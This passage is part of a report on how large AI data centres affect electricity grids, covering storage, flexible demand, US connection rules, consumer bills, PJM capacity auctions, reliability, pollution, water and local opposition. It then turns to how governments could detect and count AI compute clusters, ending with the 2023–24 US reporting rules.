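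Batteries can move some of the midday surplus to the evening, but most can discharge at full power for only a few hours. Running the 100 MW site through a 14-hour winter night would require 1,400 MWh of storage, while a typical four-hour battery of 100 MW holds 400 MWh. Several cloudy days in a row would require far more. The IEA reports that a data-centre operator has signed an agreement for a battery that would store four times as much energy as the previous record. Such projects could make long-duration storage cheaper, but for now a site that relied only on sun and batteries would need a lot of spare equipment.

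Batteries are already useful over much shorter periods. SPP normally limits changes in a large customer's demand to 20 MW a minute, whereas the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could change its demand by 64 MW within a second. A battery could turn that jump into a steady rise over 3.2 minutes. It would have to deliver 64 MW at first and less each second, so it would supply about 1.7 MWh in all:

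½ × 64 MW × (3.2 ÷ 60) hours = 1.7 MWh

A data centre's battery needs high power but little stored energy. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. That figure doesn't show how long the batteries could support a data centre or the grid.

### Using less power when the grid is busy

Norris and colleagues estimate that American grids have room for another 76 GW of flexible demand. Across the 22 grid regions they studied, average demand was only 53% of the peak. To use this spare capacity, a data centre would have to draw less from the grid during the busiest hours. It could run its own generators, move work to another site or slow its chips.

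The researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for regions that account for 95% of the US summer peak. For each region, they treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could supply in each season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it the customer would have to give up:

cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal peak

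If the result is negative, no cut is needed. Suppose a region's summer peak is 100 GW and a new load adds 5 GW. In an hour when existing demand is 97 GW, the new customers must cut their use by 2 GW. When existing demand is 90 GW, they can use the full 5 GW. The researchers divided each year's total cuts by the energy the new load would have used without interruption. They increased the load until this share, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

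| Share of the new load's annual energy given up | Possible new load | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The 0.25% is a share of energy, equal for one data centre to about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours, or 1% of the year, and most would be partial.

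AI chips are expensive to leave idle, but losing 0.25% of a 1 GW site's computing would waste about $19 million a year, less than the $21 million it would lose by waiting one more day for power. On these figures, a developer should readily accept the cuts if they bring the connection forward by even a few weeks. The cost could be higher, however. Customers may want the service most on the same afternoons when the grid is busy, and a company that stops serving them could lose more than the cost of the chips. A training run that stops abruptly may also lose the work done since it last saved its progress.

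A more serious difficulty is that the study compares total demand with total supply in each region and leaves out the limits of transmission lines. A region can have several spare gigawatts while the line to a particular data centre is already full. The study also leaves out how quickly power plants can change their output. Norris and colleagues present the result as a first estimate and warn against reading it as the load that grids could accept. Their method may also understate the room for new load, because utilities keep more capacity than their highest past demand required.

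The spare capacity may not be where companies want to build. PJM's share of the 76 GW is 13.3 GW, less than half of the 30 GW it expected data centres to add by 2030. Even with cuts of 1%, the region would have room for only 23.6 GW. Flexible demand could let many data centres connect before new plants are ready, but PJM would still need the plants.

Trials suggest that AI data centres can make at least some of the necessary cuts. Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several American states, Europe and Taiwan, and in 2025 it agreed with two American utilities to do the same with machine-learning work. That May, the start-up Emerald AI and its partners cut the power use of 256 AI chips in Phoenix by 25% for three hours while the most urgent tasks kept running. The test lasted longer than the average cut in the Duke study. But a 25% cut would have been enough in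 only about 50 of the 85 hours, and in 12 of the others the data centre would have had to cut its use by more than half. Generators or batteries would have to cover the difference. A cluster of 256 chips is also far smaller than the sites that now need connections.

Bitcoin miners have gone further in cutting their electricity use. One company in Texas has at times cut its demand by up to 95%, and in one month it earned more from reducing its use than from mining. Miners use cheaper machines and have no customers waiting for an answer, so their experience is a poor guide to what AI data centres can do. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be cutting their demand if it were easy.

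### New federal and PJM connection rules

In the United States, federal and state regulators divide responsibility for data-centre connections. FERC regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. Power plants have had standard federal connection procedures for more than twenty years, but large customers have not. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told FERC to consider creating such procedures for large customers.

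On 18 June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the regional grid operators under its authority instead of setting a single national procedure. The orders required each operator to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this approach reduces the risk of litigation. The approach also allows for regional differences, but a developer comparing sites in several regions must still learn several sets of rules. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to provide them (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

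In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. PJM had no clear rules for how such a customer should apply, what a study should cover or how the customer should operate once connected. It also had no service for customers without their own power plant who were willing to use less electricity at busy times. FERC wanted clearer information about the cost of upgrades and a standard agreement for recovering that cost. It said the new rules should leave existing commercial arrangements largely unchanged.

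SPP had already made many of these changes. In January 2026 FERC approved SPP's special studies for large customers, who must also send live data and let the operator disconnect them remotely. Power plants built to serve a large customer no more than two substations away could use a faster process. In June FERC approved an interruptible service that customers can use for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades or enough generation. This applies the idea behind the Duke study, although SPP does not promise to keep interruptions below 0.25%.

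PJM has had more trouble. In June 2026 FERC approved its fast-track review for power plants of at least 250 MW that can start within three years, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*. PJM will consider up to ten plants a year for two years. Twenty plants of the minimum size would provide 5 GW, a sixth of the demand growth PJM expected from data centres by 2030.

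PJM also proposed an interim service that would have cut supply to large customers without their own new generation when the region ran short. FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October. It found that PJM was intruding on the states' authority and might be discriminating between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM kept its definition of a large load and may create a register of such loads, which could help it find duplicate projects.

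On 16 November PJM tried again with a plan to study power plants and large customers together. PJM (2026) expects this to cut the study time from two years to one. Developers would have to provide money earlier in the process, along with evidence that they were ready to build. The plan includes interruptible services and would show states which upgrades data centres had made necessary. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Other grid operators filed proposals at the same time, some covering flexible demand and customers who bring their own generation (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

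Some large electricity buyers oppose PJM's plan. Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that it would slow new power plants and new customers. Studying projects jointly can avoid duplicate work, but it also exposes each project to more changes by others. Whether it saves time will probably depend on whether the earlier payments keep weak projects out. Even if PJM finishes its studies in a year, developers will still have to wait for transformers and construction crews.

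### Texas and its 474 GW of requests

FERC has little authority over ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, because that grid lies within one state. In June 2025 Texas passed its own law, Senate Bill 6, for new customers of 75 MW or more. These customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Utilities must also be able to cut these customers' power during grid emergencies.

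The requests kept growing, reaching 438 GW in June 2026, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Forecasts that included such projects implied that Texas would need to more than quadruple its electricity production within six years. ERCOT said the large number of data-centre requests had made these forecasts wrong (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*).

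State regulators responded in June by approving a process for reviewing projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Group studies can show which upgrades several projects need together, so engineers don't have to redo the calculation for each one. But in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero. By then the requests had reached an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

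The audit covers each project's owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. The energy journalist Sonal Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that developers who don't provide this information could lose access to the grid. The audit should expose projects without money or a real owner, but it also delays developers who are ready to build.

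In September the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted weaker connection rules than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable connection fee and giving developers more time to start using their power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The extra time helps developers whose transformers arrive late. But without the fee, it costs less to hold a place in the queue for a data centre that may never open, so Texas will have to rely more on the audit and other financial requirements to shorten the queue.

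## Effects on bills, reliability, air and climate

A data centre on the grid shares power plants and lines with every other customer. It can lower their bills by helping to pay for equipment that already exists, or raise them by making the region build or buy more.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

Much of a utility's spending on its grid doesn't depend on how much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh a year, so it must charge 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to recover them. A data centre then opens where the grid has spare capacity and buys 2 TWh a year, an average load of about 230 MW. The same $1 billion is now spread over 22 TWh, so the charge falls to 4.55 cents. An average American household, which uses 29 kWh a day, would save about $48 a year.

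If the grid has no spare capacity and the utility needs new plants and lines that cost $200 million a year, the price is $1.2 billion divided by 22 TWh, or 5.45 cents per kWh, and the household pays $48 more than it did before the data centre came. If they cost $100 million a year, the household's bill would not change. In the worst case, the utility builds the equipment but the data centre never opens, and the original customers have to cover the full $1.2 billion, at an extra $106 per household. The IEA considers this kind of mismatch a particular risk with data centres because their eventual demand is uncertain.

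These examples assume that everyone pays the same grid charge per kilowatt-hour. Large customers usually pay less, so households would see a smaller saving in the first case.

Where power plants sell into a regional market, a new customer can also raise the price of electricity from existing plants. Suppose a region buys 100 GW of generating capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, or $3.65 billion a year. Data centres then add 5 GW of demand, and the price rises to $200 because capacity is scarce. The data centres pay $365 million a year for their 5 GW, but everyone else's capacity bill doubles to $7.3 billion. Other customers would pay that extra $3.65 billion even if the data centres paid for every new power line they needed.

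### Prices in the states where demand grew

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, looked for these effects in past prices. Their Berkeley Lab study compared inflation-adjusted changes in average retail prices across the 48 contiguous states between 2019 and 2024. They used a regression to separate the effect of growing demand from other influences such as rooftop solar, renewable energy requirements, natural gas prices and California's wildfires. Demand growth of 10% was associated with prices 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, close to the 0.45 cents in the first example above.

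The researchers think fixed costs explain the result. Utilities spent heavily on the grid in those years, but often to repair or replace old equipment, and states with growing demand could spread that cost over more sales. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025, according to Ostrovsky.

The finding is less reassuring for households, because the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Wiser and colleagues analysed residential prices alone. Commercial customers accounted for most of the growth, and the researchers note that the usual ways of dividing costs have tended to favour large customers. The study covers all growth in demand, not just data centres, and its sample of 48 states is small.

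More importantly, its data end in 2024, when much of the grid still had spare capacity, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the relationship will hold if demand grows quickly across the country. National electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose faster than inflation in 2025, according to the research company Rhodium Group. It lists grid investment for data centres among the causes, along with gas exports and the rising cost of wind and solar power.

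### PJM's capacity auctions

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM's region. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they generate and also for capacity, a promise to be available when demand is highest. It buys capacity in an auction for a year running from June to May. According to PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024), the aim is to buy a target level of reserves at the lowest cost. PJM sets the target from its forecast of peak demand, so a data centre can affect the price before it opens.

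In July 2024 the price in PJM's capacity auction rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. PJM then agreed a temporary price cap with its states' governors and FERC, and every auction since has ended at the cap.

| Auction | Year supplied | Price per MW-day | Data centres in the peak forecast | Result against PJM's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7.9 GW | Met |
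| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 | 12.0 GW | Met, with nothing to spare |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17.1 GW | 6.5 GW short |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21.5 GW | 6.8 GW short |

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated what the auctions would have cost without data centres. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres. Over the four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the total.

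Customers began paying the higher prices in June 2025, after the period the Berkeley Lab study covers, so the two findings are compatible. Demand growth could lower average prices while the grid had spare capacity, then raise them once PJM ran short of power plants.

### The 76% rise in early 2026

Wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed the increase to "rampant demand from data centers". E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) quoted PJM's market monitor as saying that the effects on customers had been "very large and are not reversible".

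Ostrovsky attributes up to a quarter of that rise to data centres, which would be $14.69 of the $58.75 increase. That is about as much as the whole rise in capacity costs, which were $13.26 higher in January and February than a year before, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). The monitor says that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs, so a quarter is an upper limit for this part of the bill.

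Most of the increase was in the price of energy itself. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* reports that the monitor blamed fuel costs, congested transmission lines and power companies' ability to charge more when the grid was under stress. The total cost was exceptionally high in January, at $191 per megawatt-hour, but had fallen to $85 by March.

The half-year figures are a better guide to the lasting effect. From January to June 2026, wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, and Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on the capacity auctions. The difference would add about $118 a year to an average household's bill if its supplier passed on the full cost. The actual increase depends on state rules and how far ahead the supplier bought its power.

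This estimate leaves out any increase data centres caused in energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). Total demand in PJM was only 2.5% higher than in the first half of 2025, but a small increase can raise prices sharply in hours when nearly every plant is already running. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that effect, so the monitor's $11 is best read as the part of the cost it could measure.

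### Whether forecasts and market design are to blame

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM instead. They spent six months rebuilding the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells the rebuilt model and other energy data to clients and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

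Texas provides some evidence that PJM's capacity auction contributed to higher prices. Data centres have also increased demand in Texas, but its market has no comparable auction and relies less on forecasts. Ostrovsky reports that prices there rose much less than in PJM, roughly in line with the national average. However, Texas also connects new power plants faster, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auction.

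PJM's market monitor attributes the high capacity auction prices mainly to forecast demand from data centres, some of which don't exist yet. If developers cancel those projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

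The two explanations are partly compatible, because PJM would have had little growth to forecast without data centres, and the same growth would have cost other customers less in a different market. Even if the $12 billion estimate is right, it is well below the $29.4 billion that the monitor attributes to data centres, although the two figures cover different periods and may overlap.

High prices, which are meant to attract new power plants, have so far attracted few. The July 2026 auction drew only about 525 MW of new capacity, including upgrades to existing plants, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, Utility Dive reported. The price cap may discourage some investors, but it explains little of the immediate shortage. In December 2025, sellers offered only 810 MW at prices above the cap, according to PJM, while the region was 6,517 MW short. Developers face the same waits for turbines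 and grid connections as data centres do, and higher prices don't shorten those waits much.

### Making data centres pay

Regulators can protect other customers with a special tariff, which sets prices and conditions for large users. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. After the change, requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of the earlier ones were speculative.

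Virginia's regulator approved similar terms for Dominion, the state's largest utility, in November 2025. From 2027, new customers of 25 MW or more will have to sign 14-year contracts. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity.

These tariffs deal well with data centres that never open or open half empty, but they do much less about regional prices. AEP Ohio's customers buy capacity in the same PJM market as the rest of the region, so a data centre in Ohio that pays all its local costs can still raise the price for a household in New Jersey.

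The monitor therefore wants PJM to remove data centres from the main auction and buy capacity for them in a separate one, where they would pay for the scarcity they cause. The proposal would work best if it brought new plants into the market. If data centres could contract with existing plants, the main auction would lose supply as well as demand, and other customers might gain very little.

PJM has chosen milder measures. In June 2026 it began matching large customers with developers of new power plants for contracts, often for ten years or more. PJM (2026) also planned a special "backstop" purchase of new capacity, with the costs divided according to the states' preferences. That division will largely determine whether households pay.

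### Power shortages

Grid planners in PJM aim for enough capacity that shortages force them to cut customers off no more than once in ten years. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of that standard for the year starting June 2028. Capacity would exceed expected peak demand by 14.7%, compared with a target of 20%. PJM says the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it would have to run the system with more risk.

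The forecast used for the auction included 21.5 GW of data-centre demand, more than three times the shortfall. If a third of that demand did not appear, PJM would have about enough capacity. Uncertainty in the forecast therefore matters as much for reliability as for prices.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the United States and Canada, has warned of the same problem more widely. In its 2024 assessment, it found that more than half of the continent faced an elevated or high risk of shortages within ten years. In its 2025 assessment, it raised its forecast of growth in summer peak demand over the next decade from 132 GW to 224 GW, mainly because of data centres. NERC builds these totals from forecasts by utilities and grid operators, so the totals probably include some of the same duplicate and speculative projects as the connection queues.

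### Data centres that disconnect together

A sudden drop in demand can also destabilize a grid, because generators must match demand from second to second. If a large load disconnects, power plants produce more than customers use, and voltage and frequency rise until operators or automatic controls reduce the plants' output.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds. About 60 data centres then switched to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost around 1,500 MW of demand.

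NERC's review of the incident found that the data centres' protective equipment had worked as designed. Many of their backup power systems use batteries to ride through one or two voltage dips, but after three within a minute they disconnect from the grid until someone reconnects them by hand. These settings made sense for individual buildings but caused difficulty because dozens of neighbouring buildings had similar settings and experienced the same dips.

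Operators brought the voltage down and no customers lost power. A larger drop in demand could be harder to control, and one campus can now use about as much power as those 60 data centres stopped drawing. If a site as large as Colossus 2 took all its power from the grid, a single wrong setting there could have the same effect as the event in Virginia.

The remedy is relatively inexpensive. Grid operators can require data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips, as they already require of many power plants, and to reconnect gradually after longer ones. On-site batteries can power the servers in the meantime. Grid operators also need to know in advance the settings that control when data centres disconnect, which owners have not always disclosed.

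### Air pollution in Memphis

When gas burns at high temperatures, nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine to form nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs and can aggravate asthma and other respiratory diseases. The turbines that xAI brought to Memphis to power Colossus 1 reportedly had no pollution controls, and they stood near neighbourhoods that already had several industrial sources of pollution.

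In 2025, University of Tennessee researchers who analysed satellite measurements for TIME magazine found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the data centre had risen by 79% since the turbines arrived. This is good evidence that the turbines affected the local air, but it doesn't show how much more pollution residents breathed. Satellites measure the gas through the whole depth of the atmosphere instead of at street level, and the peak can rise much more than the average.

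xAI responded that its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws, and it said that the permanent ones would have equipment to remove most of the nitrogen oxides. The city of Memphis commissioned air tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which had photographed the turbines, objected that the tests left out ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. Two days of testing could also miss the worst conditions, since pollution depends on the wind and on how many turbines are running.

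Most data centres don't have this effect on their neighbours. Many are far from dense housing or take their electricity from the grid, as Ostrovsky notes, although generating that electricity can cause pollution near the power plant. The Memphis case is mainly a warning about moving too fast, because pollution controls for gas turbines are a mature technology and a developer who waits for a permit before starting the turbines can install the controls first.

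### Carbon emissions and gas

Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation worldwide. In its central forecast, data centres use roughly two and a half times as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because the IEA expects the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour to fall from about 0.36 kg to 0.29 kg.

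On-site gas makes that improvement harder. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the smaller turbines that developers can install quickly emit more. If an efficient plant supplied all the electricity for a 1 GW site that uses 7.1 TWh a year, it would emit about 2.8 million tonnes annually. By Ostrovsky's figures, nonrenewable sources now provide about 65% of data centres' electricity, up from 60% in 2020. The share for the American grid as a whole is 57%. Gas emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal, so a data centre that runs on gas is still cleaner than one in a region that burns mostly coal.

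The timing of construction may matter more than today's small share. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, long after the chips it was built to power have been scrapped. On-site gas will have a limited effect on emissions if developers use it only until they get a grid connection, but the effect will last for decades if the plants keep running because their owners have already paid for them.

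AI could also reduce emissions by helping people run factories, buildings and grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. But it estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. Many of the savings would come from older, specialised kinds of machine learning, so they are a weak argument for building larger clusters to train language models.

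### Water

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. Evaporating one litre removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that removed 100 MW of heat this way for a full day would need about 3.6 million litres, roughly what 3,200 American households use in a day. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them accounted for around 800 billion litres more.

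Data centres' direct water use is tiny compared with national water use, but a large site can strain the supply of a small town or a dry region. Operators can avoid most evaporation with sealed cooling loops and fans or chillers, but these generally use more electricity, so a community that asks a developer to save water may need more power from its utility.

### Local opposition

The IEA now treats public acceptance as a constraint on construction, alongside shortages of chips and grid connections. In a 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, 44% of American voters said they would welcome a data centre nearby and 42% would oppose one. Residents object to higher bills, pollution, noise, tax breaks and the loss of farmland. Many of these effects are local, while most of the people who use the computing live elsewhere. A data centre can bring a town a lot of tax revenue but few permanent jobs.

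Opponents blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. These sums are the announced values of the projects, some of which might never have gone ahead anyway. They also overstate the loss of computing capacity, because a developer who fails in one place can try another.

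In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents protested about its use of water and electricity. The developer continued with the same site, outside the city limits, and replaced the water-based cooling with a system that uses very little water but more electricity.

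## Finding and counting large AI clusters

The chillers, power lines and turbines that neighbours object to also make large data centres difficult to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024), written by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argues that governments could use this visibility to oversee AI. It says a finished model is hard to control because anyone who obtains a copy can run it on a few chips, and criminals or foreign governments may steal one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a regulator is much more likely to notice it.

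### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement to rate compute against the other inputs to a model and against the trained model itself.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
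| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. The example used in 2024 was an Amazon system with 20,000 H100s, which needed about 25 MW. In November 2026 the computing equipment at Colossus 2 could draw nearly 50 times as much, so the argument has become stronger for the largest sites. It is less convincing for other sites, because by December 2026 Epoch AI had found only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, which explains part of the gap. A government could also consult utility records and classified satellite images.

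Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Many AI developers rent their chips, so a government could act through the owner, as long as the owner is within its reach and the government is willing to act. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

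An inspector can measure a cluster's compute by counting the chips and looking up their speed. Outsiders usually have to infer the chip type, as Epoch AI did at Huawei's Wuhu site, so their counts are much less reliable.

The supply chain is concentrated because very few companies can make advanced chips. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. Chip design has since become more varied, with Google and Amazon designing their own chips. ASML still has no competitor, but China is building a separate supply chain, which Western governments would find much harder to monitor.

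Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. Rules for large clusters could therefore leave phones, laptops and almost all other computers alone.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

These properties could help governments in three ways. One is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI and with how much compute. A government could get this information from public sources, from reports by cloud companies or by keeping a register of chips. For the register, manufacturers would give each chip an identifier, and every seller would record who bought it. A factory would find it hard to make unregistered chips in secret because so few factories can make AI chips.

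Allocation means influencing who gets compute. The United States and the United Kingdom, for example, have programmes that give researchers access to computing they could not otherwise afford. Enforcement means using compute to make developers obey rules. For example, a cloud company might refuse to run a very large job until the customer submits a safety audit. Engineers might also design chips that stop working without a valid licence, but Sastry and colleagues call such technical controls highly speculative. They also disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable. The same controls could let a government favour powerful companies or spy on its citizens.

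Allocation and enforcement depend on visibility, since a government can't withhold chips from a developer it doesn't know about. Visibility also requires the least new technology of the three.

### What permits and power equipment reveal

According to Epoch AI, an application for an air-quality permit often goes beyond listing generators and may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Almost every large site also has a substation, even one that starts with on-site generation, because such a site usually connects to the grid later. Substations are outdoors in the United States but often inside a building in China, where analysts can still see the cables coming out.

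Combining several rough estimates can give a fairly good one. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, including reported figures, the cooling equipment and the likely number of chips. These gave estimates from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Relying on a single source can be misleading. For example, backup generators used to be a good guide to a data centre's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install fewer than they would need to run everything.

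Generating power on site doesn't make a cluster much harder to find, because gas turbines have visible exhaust stacks and need their own permits. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer built underground. Hiding a cluster would probably add considerably to its cost, and one that drew 150 MW would still release 150 MW of heat.

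### The satellite study of Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists studied how much an analyst can learn from optical satellite images. A professional image analyst examined a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, then compared the images with public statements and permits.

The developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had begun work on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, even at ten metres per pixel. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and part of the building still had no steel frame in late August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped. It first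 promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase.

In Memphis, the analyst used one substation to estimate the capacity of another. A map from the local utility listed a planned substation at 150 MW. Later images showed a second one of about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's plans confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. The images were more useful for checking compliance with the air permit, which allowed 15 gas turbines. In October 2025 they showed 12.

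These cases show that satellite images can expose a false or premature claim about a known site. They provide little evidence on whether analysts can find an unknown one, because the analyst chose two well-documented sites and knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres without already knowing where they are, since the buildings can look like warehouses. Smaller ones may occupy ordinary offices or factories. Clouds can also block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars.

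Optical images can't show the chips inside a finished building. Pictures taken during construction sometimes reveal where the rows of racks will go, which gives a rough idea of how many there will be. Thermal images may help show whether a building is operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can detect differences in heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But an analyst couldn't tell from a warm roof whether the computers were training a model or answering users' questions.

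Even when a site's size can be estimated well, it may be unclear whose models run there, because AI companies often keep their agreements with data-centre owners secret. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI listed neither the owner nor the user of the chips at the large site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

### The American reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

The US government briefly required owners of large clusters to report some of what satellites can't show. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, this applied to machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20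 operations a second for AI training. The order also covered very large training runs.

On 26 January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have to report any cluster above the limit that they had acquired or planned to acquire in the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

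The proposal raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. An owner with two linked sites, each too small to be reportable on its own, might therefore have had to report them as one cluster. This would have dealt with one weakness of the original order, because developers were already finding ways to train across several sites.

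The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for the rule, said it needed the information to ensure that AI was reliable and could withstand cyberattacks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). Compute is indeed only a rough guide to what a model can do, but that is a more serious problem for rules about models than for a list of clusters, which only needs to record how much computing each owner has.

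The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The survey and the proposed rule had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. A later president could therefore order similar reports without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps those powers in force.

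### The 10^20 limit in chips and megawatts

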